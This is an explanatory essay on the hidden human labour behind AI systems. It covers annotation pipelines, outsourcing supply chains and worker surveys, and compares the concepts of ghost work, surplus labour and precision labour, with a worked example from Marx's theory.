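# Hidden labour in AI production: ghost work, surplus labour and precision labour

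## What data work is and who does it

Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling, checking and correcting data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Data workers gather those examples, discard the useless ones and label what the rest contain. They also check the finished system's output and correct its mistakes. Few of them are engineers, and few work directly for the company that sells the product.

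Most of the hours in data work go to annotation, which means attaching labels to data, such as outlining a pedestrian in an image or ranking two chatbot answers. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes the usual procedure as formulating a task, drawing up a set of labels to represent the "ground truth" (the answers developers will treat as correct), and applying the labels to the data. Small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most of the categories and instructions, and large numbers of other people apply them, often for low pay or none.

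Researchers disagree about what counts as data work. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) includes the preparation and evaluation of datasets and model outputs. It excludes software developers, as well as moderators who remove social media posts, unless the moderators' decisions feed into an AI system. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, includes content moderation.

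### From the client to the worker and back

A company developing a car has far more footage from its test car cameras than it can afford to label. Before labelling begins, staff and software pick out frames with good light and a clear view, or frames that show a rare event.

The developer then buys labour, perhaps by contracting an annotation firm or a larger vendor that passes the job on. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) traced one such supply chain from Madagascar and other French-speaking African countries to European clients, through companies in Morocco and Tunisia that handle administration, technical matters and management. A chain like this is hard for workers to follow. Participants in the Aapti Institute's consultation on Africa described workers who could not tell which company was responsible for their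 wages, and who drew boxes around objects without learning what the data was for.

The supply chain is also hard to trace from outside. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva, of the research organisation SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediary companies between them, 18 of which appear to work for Amazon. Silva had to compile the list from public sources and says it is probably incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

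Muldoon and colleagues observed the next stage in April and May 2023, when they visited three offices of Sama, an annotation company, in Nairobi, Kenya, and Gulu, Uganda, and interviewed 46 workers and managers. An annotator there opens the frame in a labelling program, either Sama's own or the client's, and marks it up according to the client's instructions. For rough work, the annotator draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each car or pedestrian. Finer work requires a polygon that closely follows the object's outline, or semantic segmentation, in which the annotator marks the precise edges of objects to separate areas of the picture. Some clients send three-dimensional laser scans, known as LiDAR data, and Sama ranked labelling these among the hardest tasks to learn.

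A quality analyst then checks the frame. Every project at Sama had to aim for at least 95% accuracy, and clients in the self-driving business sometimes wanted 98% or 99%. The researchers watched one supervisor check whether the annotators had labelled every object in a street scene correctly. When the instructions did not settle a case, Sama's team asked the client. Clients also ran their own audits and sent back work that fell short.

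Once the client accepts the batch, its engineers use it to train the model, usually without the annotation firm. On the road, the model's accuracy drops in scenes unlike anything in its training data. Data workers may then review its output and correct wrong labels, and the corrected frames can go into the next round of training. Muldoon and colleagues call the whole sequence the AI data pipeline. They present it as an idealised order, drawn mainly from image work, and real projects skip or repeat steps.

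Chatbots need a different kind of label. A worker reads a question and two answers from the model, picks the better answer, and may rewrite it. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) lists tone, ethical norms and possible harm, as well as accuracy, as things the worker looks for. Developers use many such choices to train the model to give answers that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can also use rewritten answers directly as examples for the model to imitate.

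Intermediaries do much of the hiring here too. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how language model developers set values and gather data, quotes Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on its use of "several data work platforms". Workers on those platforms choose between outputs, rate them on various criteria and try to provoke unsafe ones. For a 2022 study, Anthropic's researchers recruited mainly American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They selected the most prolific workers and did not screen them by how closely their answers agreed.

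### Preparing, checking and standing in

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sorted this labour by function in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*. In preparation, workers produce training data, for example by outlining a pedestrian in an image. In verification, they check a trained model's output. In impersonation, they do a task that the customer may think a machine is doing.

Impersonation is not necessarily fraud. Some tasks are hard to automate, and companies openly sell human help with them. Casilli and colleagues give the example of telling offensive posts from acceptable ones, which requires subjective judgement. Amazon's Augmented AI service lets business customers build human labour into an automated process, and its advertising, quoted by Silva, offers a round-the-clock workforce of more than 500,000 independent contractors. These customers know that people are involved, though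 their own users may not know. In China, among other places, "AI trainer" is a job title for people who annotate data and also complement or stand in for AI systems, so one person may switch between these functions in a day.

### Four working arrangements

Muldoon and colleagues sort the organisations behind data work into six types, based on how the workers are employed and who organises the work. The workers are either self-employed and scattered or employees on a site, and the organiser is a general outsourcing business, a specialist in AI data, or the AI company itself. A coarser division better describes the workers' own situation, and it has to include people the typology leaves out because data work is not their occupation.

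**Online task platforms** post short jobs as an open call. Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005, is the best known; others include Microworkers and Clickworker. The workers are independent contractors paid per task. They rarely receive training for a particular client's data, and clients can refuse to pay for work they dislike.

**Outsourcing firms with offices**, known in the trade as business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, employ people in one place, under supervisors. Some also run call centres and payrolls, while Sama in East Africa and CloudFactory in Nepal specialise in AI data. They charge clients more than platforms do, but offer closer quality control, better security and somebody to send faulty work back to. GIZ finds that most of the workers are on short-term contracts, although many at Sama had stayed for three to five years. Workers who share a building can also strike,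 which a scattered workforce can hardly do.

**Specialist contractors** are self-employed and work online, and clients hire them for their expertise. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 people in the United States who work through Outlier, a platform of the annotation company Scale AI. Of these, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and 94% had other professional or academic activities. The study is weak evidence about annotators in general because it covers only one company's contractors, and Scale AI supplied data for it and hosts it on its website. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the same group as less comfortable, made up of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees but no job.

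**People who collect data within another job** include nurses who fill in extra fields on a form, or farmers who photograph diseased leaves, because a developer needs the records. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) acknowledge that medical and education professionals do data work, as do internet users when they solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. But they reserve the term for outsourced labour because that is what their study examines. This is reasonable for one study, but when most studies do the same, both the literature on data workers and the counts of them leave out people like these nurses and farmers.

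These arrangements overlap. Silva lists Appen as an outsourcing firm, while GIZ lists it as a platform. Uber has begun to offer its American drivers small digital tasks, such as recording voice samples. In September 2025 it started a pilot in 12 Indian cities in which drivers label data through the same app they use to find passengers.

### Who the workers are, and how many

The best comparative evidence on the workers comes from Casilli and colleagues, who collected questionnaires and interviews in four countries between 2018 and 2023. They chose the countries partly to look beyond Mechanical Turk and the English-speaking world, on which earlier research had concentrated.

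| Country | Where the researchers found workers | Questionnaires | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Two international platforms | 283 | Two thirds men; 70% under 35; over half with a degree; main income for three quarters |
| Brazil | One international platform | 477 | Almost two thirds women; as young as in Venezuela; sole source of income for about one third |
| Madagascar | Small local companies | 296 | Over two thirds men; nine in ten under 35; three quarters with a degree |
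| France | One Paris-based platform | 909 | Mostly women; almost two thirds aged 25 to 44; two in five with a degree; extra income for over two thirds |

The differences follow local conditions. Venezuelans turned to international platforms because the platforms paid in hard currency while inflation was destroying local wages. Many people in Madagascar lack the internet access to work from home, so small companies provide desks and connections and take contracts from French start-ups. In France, the tasks require knowledge of the local language and culture, and more than one in five workers lives below the poverty line. None of these samples was drawn at random from the country's data workers. The French sample, for instance, comes from a single platform that recruits only French residents. The samples are therefore better evidence of the kinds of people who do data work than of their exact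 proportions.

Casilli and colleagues describe data work flowing from South-East Asia and India to Europe and the United States, from Africa to Europe, and from Latin America to North America. Old colonial and language ties explain much of this pattern.

Nobody has a reliable count of the total. GIZ says only that there are "millions". *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study by Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023), estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work of any kind. The Bank's summary of the study lists design, software development, consulting and translation alongside microwork. The low figure comes from web scraping and website traffic, and the high one from a survey in 17 countries that also counted people who did only a few hours of such work a week. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mistakenly cites the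 range as a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers".

The range is not an upper limit on the number of data workers either, because it covers online gig workers and not, for example, annotators who work in an office in Nairobi. The low figure also leaves out China, where the government is extending its official labelling pilots to 39 cities, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

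National estimates are smaller. In research published in 2020, Casilli and colleagues estimated that around 260,000 people took part in France. Using Scale AI's data and its own estimate of the market's size, Oxford Economics put the number of people in the United States with earnings from annotation in 2024 at nearly 200,000, with a further 9,000 full-time jobs. Platforms report much higher numbers. Clickworker alone had 4.5 million registered workers when Casilli and colleagues wrote, but some accounts may be inactive, and one person may hold several. This evidence makes a world total in the millions plausible, but it doesn't support a more exact figure.

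### Three accounts of hidden labour

In 2019, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave the name "ghost work" to paid human work that keeps automated services running, unseen by users and the public. They claim that automation keeps creating such work and hiding the people who do it, whether or not the task is related to training AI.

In 2022, Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan used "surplus labour" to mean the labour that field experts put into AI models, which they argue should be accounted for. Karl Marx had used the term for the part of the working day beyond what is needed to produce the equivalent of the worker's wage.

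Zhang, Yang, Miceli, Haimson and Thomas introduced the term "precision labour" in 2025 for the hidden and excessive work of removing ambiguity so that AI data appears accurate. They claim that much of this accuracy is performative, meaning that workers produce and display it to satisfy a client's measure, which is not the same as matching an independent truth.

Ghost work, surplus labour and precision labour overlap but have different meanings. Someone who transcribes receipts at home for an expenses app does ghost work. The task requires no field expertise and may involve no ambiguity to remove. A nurse who enters extra records for a model, for no extra pay, does surplus labour in the 2022 sense, and the hospital can see that work. An annotator who redraws the same pedestrian to raise a batch's accuracy from 97% to 98% does precision labour, and the client may keep a record of that annotator's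 error rate.

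## Ghost work and the case that automation hides its workers

In *Ghost Work* (2019), Gray and Suri describe on-demand work, in which companies split projects into pieces and send them through software to whoever is available. They argue that this form of employment is neither good nor bad in itself, but becomes ghost work when the law does not clearly define it and the customers who benefit cannot see it. Their *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019) defines ghost work as labour conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue" what people contribute. Gray told the journalist Karen Hao that work a company can source, schedule and deliver through software arguably becomes ghost work when the seller markets it as involving no humans.

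By that test, ghost work is a way of arranging and selling a job, whether the job is labelling photographs, captioning a video or correcting a tax return. Gray and Suri also use the term more loosely, for almost anything people do on the platforms they studied.

Over five years, the team held more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses in the United States and India, and ran dozens of experiments and network analyses. They also watched people work at home. They focused on four platforms: Mechanical Turk; the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), which Microsoft built for its own use; LeadGenius, a start-up with social aims; and Amara, a non-profit site for captioning and translating video. Both researchers worked for Microsoft. They included LeadGenius and Amara partly to show how much a company can do to improve conditions, so the four platforms are not a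 cross-section of the industry.

Joan, one of the people Gray and Suri met, lives in Houston with her 81-year-old mother and labels pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. With years of practice, she makes about $40 in a ten-hour day on Mechanical Turk. Gray and Suri report that only 4% of workers there earn more than $7.25 an hour, the American federal minimum wage. Kala, in Bangalore, has a degree in electrical engineering and sorts phrases for UHRS. When she can't tell whether some English slang is indecent, she asks her teenage sons. Justin, who looks after two small boys, took a job labelling pictures of camelback couches and had to look up the terms before he could answer.

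### The last mile

Gray and Suri expect companies to go on needing human workers because of what they call the paradox of automation's last mile. The last mile is the gap between what people can do and what software cannot yet do. Engineers who want to close it need people at two points. Before a program can recognise a camelback couch, somebody has to label at least a few hundred pictures of one. Once the program is in use, somebody has to handle the cases its examples did not cover, often within seconds. In 2012, when the presidential candidate Mitt Romney spoke of "binders full of women", the phrase rose rapidly in Twitter's list of trending topics, and Twitter needed people to work out whether this was a hack, a glitch or real interest.

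The software learns from the workers' answers and needs less help with the problem they were working on. By then its makers have found another task for it, or the product has created a new problem, as social media did with moderating posts. Each round of automation therefore ends some temporary jobs and creates others. Gray and Suri trace this pattern back well before computers. In the late 1800s, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make shirt details by hand because the work was too delicate for the factory floor.

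Events since 2019 support a good part of this. Some of Gray and Suri's examples of tasks that software can't manage have dated, but ranking chatbot answers, now a staple of data work, was barely an occupation when they wrote. Their argument is weaker where they say that the desire to eliminate human labour "always" generates new tasks, because history and cases can't establish a law. Nor can they show whether the new tasks will be as numerous or as well paid as the old ones. Their guide also includes a projection that 60% of today's global employment will probably become on-demand gig work by 2055, which assumes that the growth rates of a young industry will hold for decades.

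### How an interface hides a person

An application programming interface (API) is the set of instructions that one program accepts from another. A programmer who needs a currency conversion sends a request in the agreed form and receives an answer, without having to know how it was produced. Programmers learn to ignore what lies behind an interface because large systems would otherwise be too complicated to build. Amazon's Mechanical Turk put people behind such an interface. Amazon's engineers had failed to write software that could find duplicate product pages in its shop, so they built a website that paid people to check each page. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

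The communication scholar Lilly Irani spent four years among the platform's workers and employers. *The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) describes how an employer, whom Amazon calls a requester, submits a task and a price through a web page or a few lines of code. Workers see a short description, the price, a sample and whatever name the requester chooses to display. Several workers may do the same task, in which case the requester usually takes the most common answer as correct. The results arrive in a spreadsheet or go straight into the requester's program. Each answer comes with the time it took and a string of letters and numbers that identifies the worker. Requesters can refuse to pay without giving a reason. *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers* (Irani, 2015) points out that a worker may have hundreds of employers in a year without meeting any of them.

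Workers can stay hidden without anyone lying, because scale alone makes it impractical for requesters to get to know them. Dahn Tamir, a large requester, told Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's email costs more than the worker's pay for the task.

The public is even further removed from these workers. Gray and Suri illustrate this with Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file. They imagine a driver in Chicago who has shaved off his beard. Uber's software finds a mismatch and suspends his account, and the two pictures go through another company, CrowdFlower, to a woman in Hyderabad. She compares the eyes and the dimples while a timer runs, then clicks "okay". The system clears the driver and he picks up his passenger, but neither of them knows the woman exists. Gray and Suri reconstructed this scene without ever having watched the task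 being done, but they estimate that about 13,000 such checks take place each day, or one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States.

Irani describes a similar case in robotics, where the company Willow Garage used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" robots clean houses. The company's researchers openly explained that people would help until AI could recognise everyday objects and plan around them, but someone who saw only the robot would not have known that people were involved.

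Sellers have a financial incentive to look automated. At an industry panel that Irani attended, the head of a crowdsourcing start-up asked whether it was a labour business or a software business. An investor answered that software has a higher "multiplier", a rule of thumb for estimating a company's value, and admitted to having hoped that the money was going into technology. This one exchange shows the incentive, but not how large the difference in valuation is. Requesters on Mechanical Turk also save money because they pay only for data, with no staff to train or office to maintain. Gray and Suri argue that the old costs of recruiting, training and keeping workers now fall on the workers themselves.

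Sharon Chiarella, then the Amazon vice-president in charge of Mechanical Turk, told Irani that showing requesters little information about workers protects the workers from discrimination by race or gender. Gray and Suri met people whom this anonymity had helped, including Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi who lost the use of his legs in an accident and was repeatedly rejected during at least a year of looking for a job. On UHRS nobody could see his disability, and he worked almost 200 hours in a month. The protection is only partial, however, because requesters can filter workers by country. At one meetup, Irani heard young engineers joke about blocking anyone who could answer a question about cricket, which would catch Indians who had given a false location.

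### Heteromation and the culture of microwork

In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, published five years before *Ghost Work*, the informatics researchers Ekbia and Nardi argued that people displaced by automation were returning to work in a different way. They contrasted automation, which aims to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, with "heteromation", which pushes critical tasks onto the system's users. In *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia (2017) use the word for computer-mediated labour that creates value for an organisation but pays the worker little or nothing. This includes work on Mechanical Turk, which pays about $2 an hour by their figure, as well as scanning your own groceries, writing restaurant reviews and sorting data for scientists as a volunteer.

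This idea adds unpaid users to the account of ghost work and raises the question of who keeps the proceeds. The work need not be hidden, since shoppers at a self-checkout can see that they are doing the cashier's job. Ekbia and Nardi (2018), in *From Form to Content*, also include Uber drivers, who supply the car and carry the risk in full view of the passenger.

Irani (2021), in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, a review of Ekbia and Nardi's book on heteromation, considers this breadth a strength and picks out people whom scholars of digital labour had mostly overlooked. Brazilian banks place "self-service" kiosks in shops far from any branch, and shop owners and internet café workers help customers use them, make repairs and offer advice. The banks give them no share of the value. Paro, a robotic seal, is sold as a companion for old people, but care home residents engage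 with it only when a carer prompts them. Irani's main criticism is that Ekbia and Nardi neglect research on race and gender, which helps explain whose abilities companies treat as free to take. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, have since applied the concept to the annotators, moderators and fact-checkers behind current AI systems.

Irani also argues, in work on Mechanical Turk, that sending tedious tasks to people they never deal with lets programmers think of themselves as innovators among equals, even though they also manage a large and badly paid workforce. Jeff Howe, a journalist who wrote a largely admiring book on crowdsourcing, described the tasks as dull and brainless and illustrated them on his blog with a picture of a primate at a keyboard. Irani argues that this kind of talk, together with the interface, produces the division between creative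 and menial workers that it seems only to describe.

Workers were also overlooked earlier in the history of computing. In early twentieth-century America, a "computer" was a highly skilled worker, almost always a woman, who did calculations for male scientists and engineers, and most later histories left these women out. Irani's evidence comes from a single platform, several formal interviews with executives, and what people said at conferences and online. It is good evidence of how technologists thought about the work, but it does not show how much that thinking lowered anyone's pay.

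### Ghostcrafting in Bangladesh

Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, applied Gray and Suri's idea to Bangladesh, where the government promotes platform work as a national development priority. They did eight months of fieldwork, in three stretches between May 2024 and August 2025, at seven sites in Dhaka and Jashore. They observed almost 60 hours of classes at training centres and interviewed 34 people, 28 of them men. They use "ghostcrafting" to mean the improvised skill with which workers sustain themselves and the AI systems that depend on them, while others leave the workers out of the record.

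Most participants began with a short course and then taught themselves. Five people had fallen for fraudulent courses. Habib, who now runs his own training centre, had no computer when he started, so he booked one at a cyber café for 10 to 12 hours a day. Six participants followed video tutorials in Chinese or Russian without knowing the language, imitating what they saw on the screen. Eight copied the profiles or sample projects of successful sellers. Participants also sought help in WhatsApp groups, and one man got his first foreign client after a more experienced friend rewrote his reply.

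Pay was a common complaint. Twelve participants described racial discrimination in wages and in the way clients spoke to them, and one said that clients may get a $50 job done in Bangladesh for $10. The major platforms take 20% of each payment. PayPal does not serve the country, so workers also lose money to agents and currency conversion. Abdullah, 29, does annotation, data entry and design at a rented desk for up to eight hours a day, and still needs a part-time job at a fuel station that pays $90 a month. These are the workers' own accounts, and Rahman and Sultana did not compare hourly earnings across countries, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

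Some workers got around the discrimination by hiding their location. One man's friend in the United States opened an account for him using the friend's own phone number and bank details, and the man worked remotely on the friend's computer. He told the researchers that he earned far more this way than he would have with a Bangladeshi profile. Another had started before he turned 18, using his elder brother's identity card. This complicates Gray and Suri's account, in which the platform conceals workers for the buyer's convenience, because some workers also conceal themselves to avoid earning less as Bangladeshis.

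Clients also hid some of the workers' labour. Rahman and Sultana recorded 14 cases in which a client bought a piece of work and barred the worker from mentioning it or showing it in a portfolio. Nine participants were offered extra money to stay anonymous, and eight were threatened with legal action for displaying finished jobs. Freelancers win new clients with their past work, so these restrictions can make it harder for them to find more.

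It is less clear how much of this applies to AI, because only 15 of the 34 freelancers did any data annotation. Others designed logos, built websites or wrote articles, and many combined several trades. Most used Upwork and Fiverr, where workers keep their reputation from job to job and exchange messages with clients. Mechanical Turk's interface involves far less contact between the two. The study is therefore stronger evidence about Bangladeshi freelancers than about the people who build AI systems.

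The study offers a small test of the last-mile paradox. One participant said there was less work because clients had turned to automated tools. Another, a transcriber, lets YouTube generate captions, tidies them up and sends them to the client. This has cut a job of two or three hours to less than 30 minutes, though it still needs some human work. It also hides the machine's work rather than the worker's, since the client believes that a person typed the text when a machine did most of it.

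### Whether "ghost" is the right word

The best argument for the metaphor is that it captures the denial that workers exist, which terms such as "low-paid" and "insecure" miss. A fashion brand may make it very hard to find out who sewed a shirt, but customers know that somebody did. In MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, Gray argues that no earlier industry had so completely sold contract labour as automation, to the point of telling customers that nobody is working there. This denial has practical consequences. A freelancer with an unpaid invoice can usually ring somebody at the company, but a worker known only by a code has no such contact. In a national survey that Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center, 30% of people doing ghost work said they had not been paid for work they had done. The survey figure is given without a comparable one for other freelancers,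 so it can't show how much of the problem is due to concealment, but the mechanism is plausible.

The metaphor's scope is a more serious problem. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, admired the book but observed that Gray and Suri sometimes apply the term to all sorts of platform workers. The reviewer thought it referred mainly to the unseen people who supply human judgement to AI systems. The broader usage also affects estimates of how many people do ghost work. Gray and Suri estimated that around 20 million Americans do it, based on a 2016 Pew survey. That survey counted people who earned money from offline as well as online tasks, so it included many who meet their customers face to face.

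Conditions vary just as widely. LeadGenius set a minimum wage, provided mentors and moved some people into full-time jobs at its Californian headquarters. Joan could expect none of this from Mechanical Turk. Even on a single platform, most people leave after a task or two, while about a fifth of the workers do about four fifths of the work.

Gray and Suri chose such different platforms to show that their conclusions held across on-demand work, and they present LeadGenius and Amara as proof that such work need not be ghostly. This is a fair answer if "ghost work" means a condition that a job can fall into or escape, but not when they apply the term to everybody on a platform. The test that Gray gave Hao is a better guide, because it counts the woman who checks the Uber driver's photograph as a ghost worker but not the driver.

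Another complaint is that the word "ghost" makes workers sound passive and helpless. Irani and Silberman (2016) made a similar point about press coverage of Mechanical Turk in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, three years before *Ghost Work* appeared. They had built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets workers review requesters, and journalists described it as a clever designer's rescue of people in a "digital sweatshop". Workers objected to being portrayed as people who needed rescuing. They already ran forums where tens of thousands of people traded advice, and one worker had quietly kept a spare copy of Turkopticon online for times when the main server was slow. Kristy Milland, who ran one of the forums, noticed that articles about pay of $1 or $2 an hour also attracted new employers looking for cheap labour.

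Rahman and Sultana chose the word "crafting" partly to recognise the workers' ingenuity, which they thought had been left out. That criticism applies more to the title of *Ghost Work* than to its contents. Gray and Suri devote a chapter to how workers help one another, and found that the most successful workers relied on such help. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers in the two countries they studied had joined because a friend referred them.

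Depending on the platform, between 29% and 54% of workers told Gray and Suri that their main motive was something other than money, such as learning a skill or being their own boss. Kumuda, a mother of two in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, earned about $350 a month, mostly on Mechanical Turk. That was more than her husband made as a repairman, and it won over in-laws who had doubted she could earn anything on a laptop. Gray and Suri conclude that people put up with ghost work largely because the service jobs open to them are worse, and they don't offer Kumuda's success as a defence of the system.

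## Surplus labour and the use of field experts as data collectors

The workers Gray and Suri met had signed up to do tasks for money. Other people supply data to AI projects while working in a different job. Some of them, whom researchers call domain experts, know far more about the subject than the engineers who want the data. For example, a farmer can recognise a diseased plant, and a radiologist can tell which shadow on a scan matters.

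Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, studied how developers use domain experts in low-resource settings, where resources such as money, equipment or digital records are scarce. Developers there often have no ready-made dataset, so they depend on local experts. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 developers and concluded that developers typecast the experts as data collectors and demanded repeatable, standardised tasks from them.

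The experts came from many fields. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, a critique of describing AI as a teammate, Sarkar (2023) lists radiologists, oncologists, farmers, wildlife patrollers, oceanologists, teachers and drivers. Sarkar adds that the systems they helped to build were meant to automate part of their own work.

Suppose a developer wants to detect crop disease from photographs. A farmer might know which disease does the most damage in the district, or that drought turns leaves the same yellow as the disease does. A developer who thinks of the farmer as a data collector asks for forty photographs from the same distance and a completed form. The project never receives the rest of what the farmer knows, even if that knowledge would have stopped the developer from training a model that mistakes drought for disease.

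### How developers explained bad data

Developers have reason to worry about bad data. Sambasivan's earlier research found that an early error can damage a model in ways nobody notices until people are using it. The developers in the 2022 study blamed poor data on the experts' poor work practices. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan group these explanations under four conceptions of the expert: as corrupt, as lazy, as non-compliant, and as the dataset itself.

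Calling an expert "corrupt", "lazy" or "non-compliant" accuses them of misconduct, such as inventing entries, skipping them or ignoring the protocol. A developer who sees the expert as the dataset itself makes no such accusation, but treats them as a store of answers to copy out and so sees no point in asking them whether the questions make sense.

According to Sarkar, the developers tried to get better data by disciplining the experts through surveillance, incentives, punishment and gamification (game features such as points and rankings). None of these measures helps an expert who thinks the form is wrong. Someone whose pay or ranking depends on completed entries has a reason to fill in every box, even when the honest answer is "can't tell". Sarkar argues that the measures left less room for subtle expert judgement.

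Some of the developers' suspicion may be justified. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020) describes an AI system that rates Indian auxiliary nurse midwives as diligent or non-diligent collectors of health data. In a field test, human monitors observed the nurses and made their own ratings. The system's ratings matched the monitors' for 24 of 36 nurses, compared with about 18 expected by chance. The system rated six of the other nurses non-diligent, while the monitors rated them diligent. When the researchers examined the data those six had collected under observation, they found evidence of poor collection in every case.

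This is reasonable evidence that some records are unreliable and that an observer can miss it. But the researchers adjusted the system's rule for haemoglobin readings after looking at the disagreements, and their published results include the adjustment, so the figures may make the system look better than it is. They checked the six nurses using the collected data, which the system also relies on, and such data rarely shows why an entry is wrong. A nurse may write down the same blood pressure for every patient because she can't be bothered to measure it, or because the cuff broke a month ago and her supervisor still expects a number.

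Developers and field workers may also want different things from the same record. In a doctoral thesis, Thakkar (2024) distinguishes between machine-learning developers, who make data fit for their purpose; data stewards, who aggregate it to meet reporting requirements; and data collectors, who gather it as part of their everyday work. A note reading "better, come back Tuesday" may be all a nurse needs to treat the patient, but it looks like non-compliance to a developer who needs a temperature and a date.

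Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed the developers but not the experts. Their interviews are good evidence of what developers believed and which remedies they chose, but they can't settle which explanation is right in a given project. To find out whether the experts were careless, or how the experts saw the developers, a researcher has to ask field workers or watch them.

### What field workers report

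India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) are women who provide basic health services door to door in their own communities. The government treats them as volunteers and pays them incentives instead of a regular salary. They also collect a great deal of data.

Bot Populi's *when care work becomes data work* describes the working day of ASHAs in Kashmir. An ASHA may walk all day over broken roads to monitor pregnant women, vaccinate infants and take medicine to the elderly. She explains and repeats instructions, and listens to worries that nobody records. Her work still isn't complete when she gets home, because it counts only once the app confirms it. Accusations of laziness are therefore unreliable when a supervisor sees only the app, because the supervisor can't tell an ASHA who made the visit and failed to record it from one who stayed at home.

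Goswami (2025), in *From Care Labor to Data Labor*, raises a different complaint, that ASHAs have become frontline data collectors without consenting or being able to opt out. More pay would not fully resolve this. A Mechanical Turk annotator can at least skip a task, whereas an ASHA who refuses to collect data puts the rest of her work at risk.

A commentary on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, describes how AI tools add to the work of community health workers. The workers have to collect extra structured data, deal with app failures, stay connected and follow the software's prompts. Many are volunteers or receive stipends that do not cover their costs, and they often pay for their own transport. The added burden is plausible, but the commentary points out that no published study has measured how much time the tools add overall.

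These accounts come from essays and commentary, which describe the work better than they show how common each problem is. They also concern digital record-keeping in general. Much of the data an ASHA enters serves ordinary health administration, and entering it becomes labour for AI only when somebody trains or tests a model on that data.

Veeraraghavan and Sambasivan did interview workers for another paper published in the same year as their study of developers. For *Inheriting Discrimination*, S P, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2022) spoke to 25 workers and seven community leaders about the spread of data-driven systems in Indian sanitation work. They found that the systems had inherited discrimination from older institutions without making this visible. Workers lacked the infrastructure to deal with the systems, which institutions deliberately kept opaque, and the software automated existing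 oppressive rules.

The sanitation workers were mainly the subjects of data held by others, so the study does not directly test what developers said about farmers and nurses. It does show what interviewing only the people who build a system can miss. S P and colleagues traced the workers' problems to institutions, whereas the developers attributed their own problems to the habits of individuals.

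### Marx's working day and a nurse's extra hour

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan end their abstract by calling for "accounting for surplus labour in AI models". The phrase appears there once, without a definition, a reference to Marx or a method of measurement, so it is better read as a recommendation than as a developed theory. Later researchers have mostly taken up the paper's other idea, deskilling. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between community organisations and AI projects, cites the paper for the claim that unequal power leads developers to deskill field workers and experts.

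Marx's use of "surplus labour" belongs to a much larger theory, set out in *Capital*. Suppose an employee is paid $50 for an eight-hour day and adds $10 of new value to the product each hour. The first five hours add value equal to the wage, and Marx calls them necessary labour. The remaining three hours are surplus labour, and the $30 they add is surplus value, which goes to the employer. Marx measures exploitation by dividing surplus labour by necessary labour, which here gives 60%.

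The employer in this example has not broken any agreement. The employee receives the full wage for all eight hours, and nothing marks the end of the fifth. Marx contrasted this with a serf who worked some days on his own plot and others on his lord's land, and so could see exactly which labour he was giving away.

Now suppose the employee is a nurse in a private hospital, and the hospital adds an hour of data entry for an AI model without raising her pay. If the extra hour adds value at the same rate, she adds $90 in nine hours and still receives $50. Surplus labour rises from three hours to four, and the rate of exploitation from 60% to 80%. Marx calls the gain from lengthening the working day absolute surplus value. Unlike an ordinary employee, the nurse can identify a specific unpaid hour, but in Marx's theory the three surplus hours she was already working count equally as surplus labour.

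The nurse's day may look identical in a public clinic, but there she produces no surplus value in the strict sense. Surplus value arises when an employer invests money in labour in order to sell the result at a profit, and a state that pays nurses from taxes and treats patients free of charge sells nothing. The nurse still works beyond the equivalent of her wage, and the state saves money by not paying her for the extra hour. Marx made the same point about teachers. In his technical sense, a schoolmaster is productive when he works to enrich the owner of a school, regardless of how well he teaches.

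If the clinic then gives its records to a company that trains a model and sells it, the company profits from the nurse's hour even though it never hired her. Her data is closer to a free raw material for the company than to the labour of its own staff, and it is unclear how to count it under Marx's simple division of the day.

| Case | Marx's sense | Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's sense |
|---|---|---|
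| An annotator with no field expertise works eight paid hours for a profit-making firm | Yes: the three hours beyond the wage | No |
| A nurse in a private hospital enters data for a model in an unpaid ninth hour | Yes: four hours, with surplus value if the data entry forms part of what the hospital sells | Yes |
| A nurse in a public clinic does the same | She works beyond her wage but produces no surplus value in the strict sense | Yes |
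| A farmer photographs leaves for a model without pay | Not directly, since there is no wage to divide the day | Yes |

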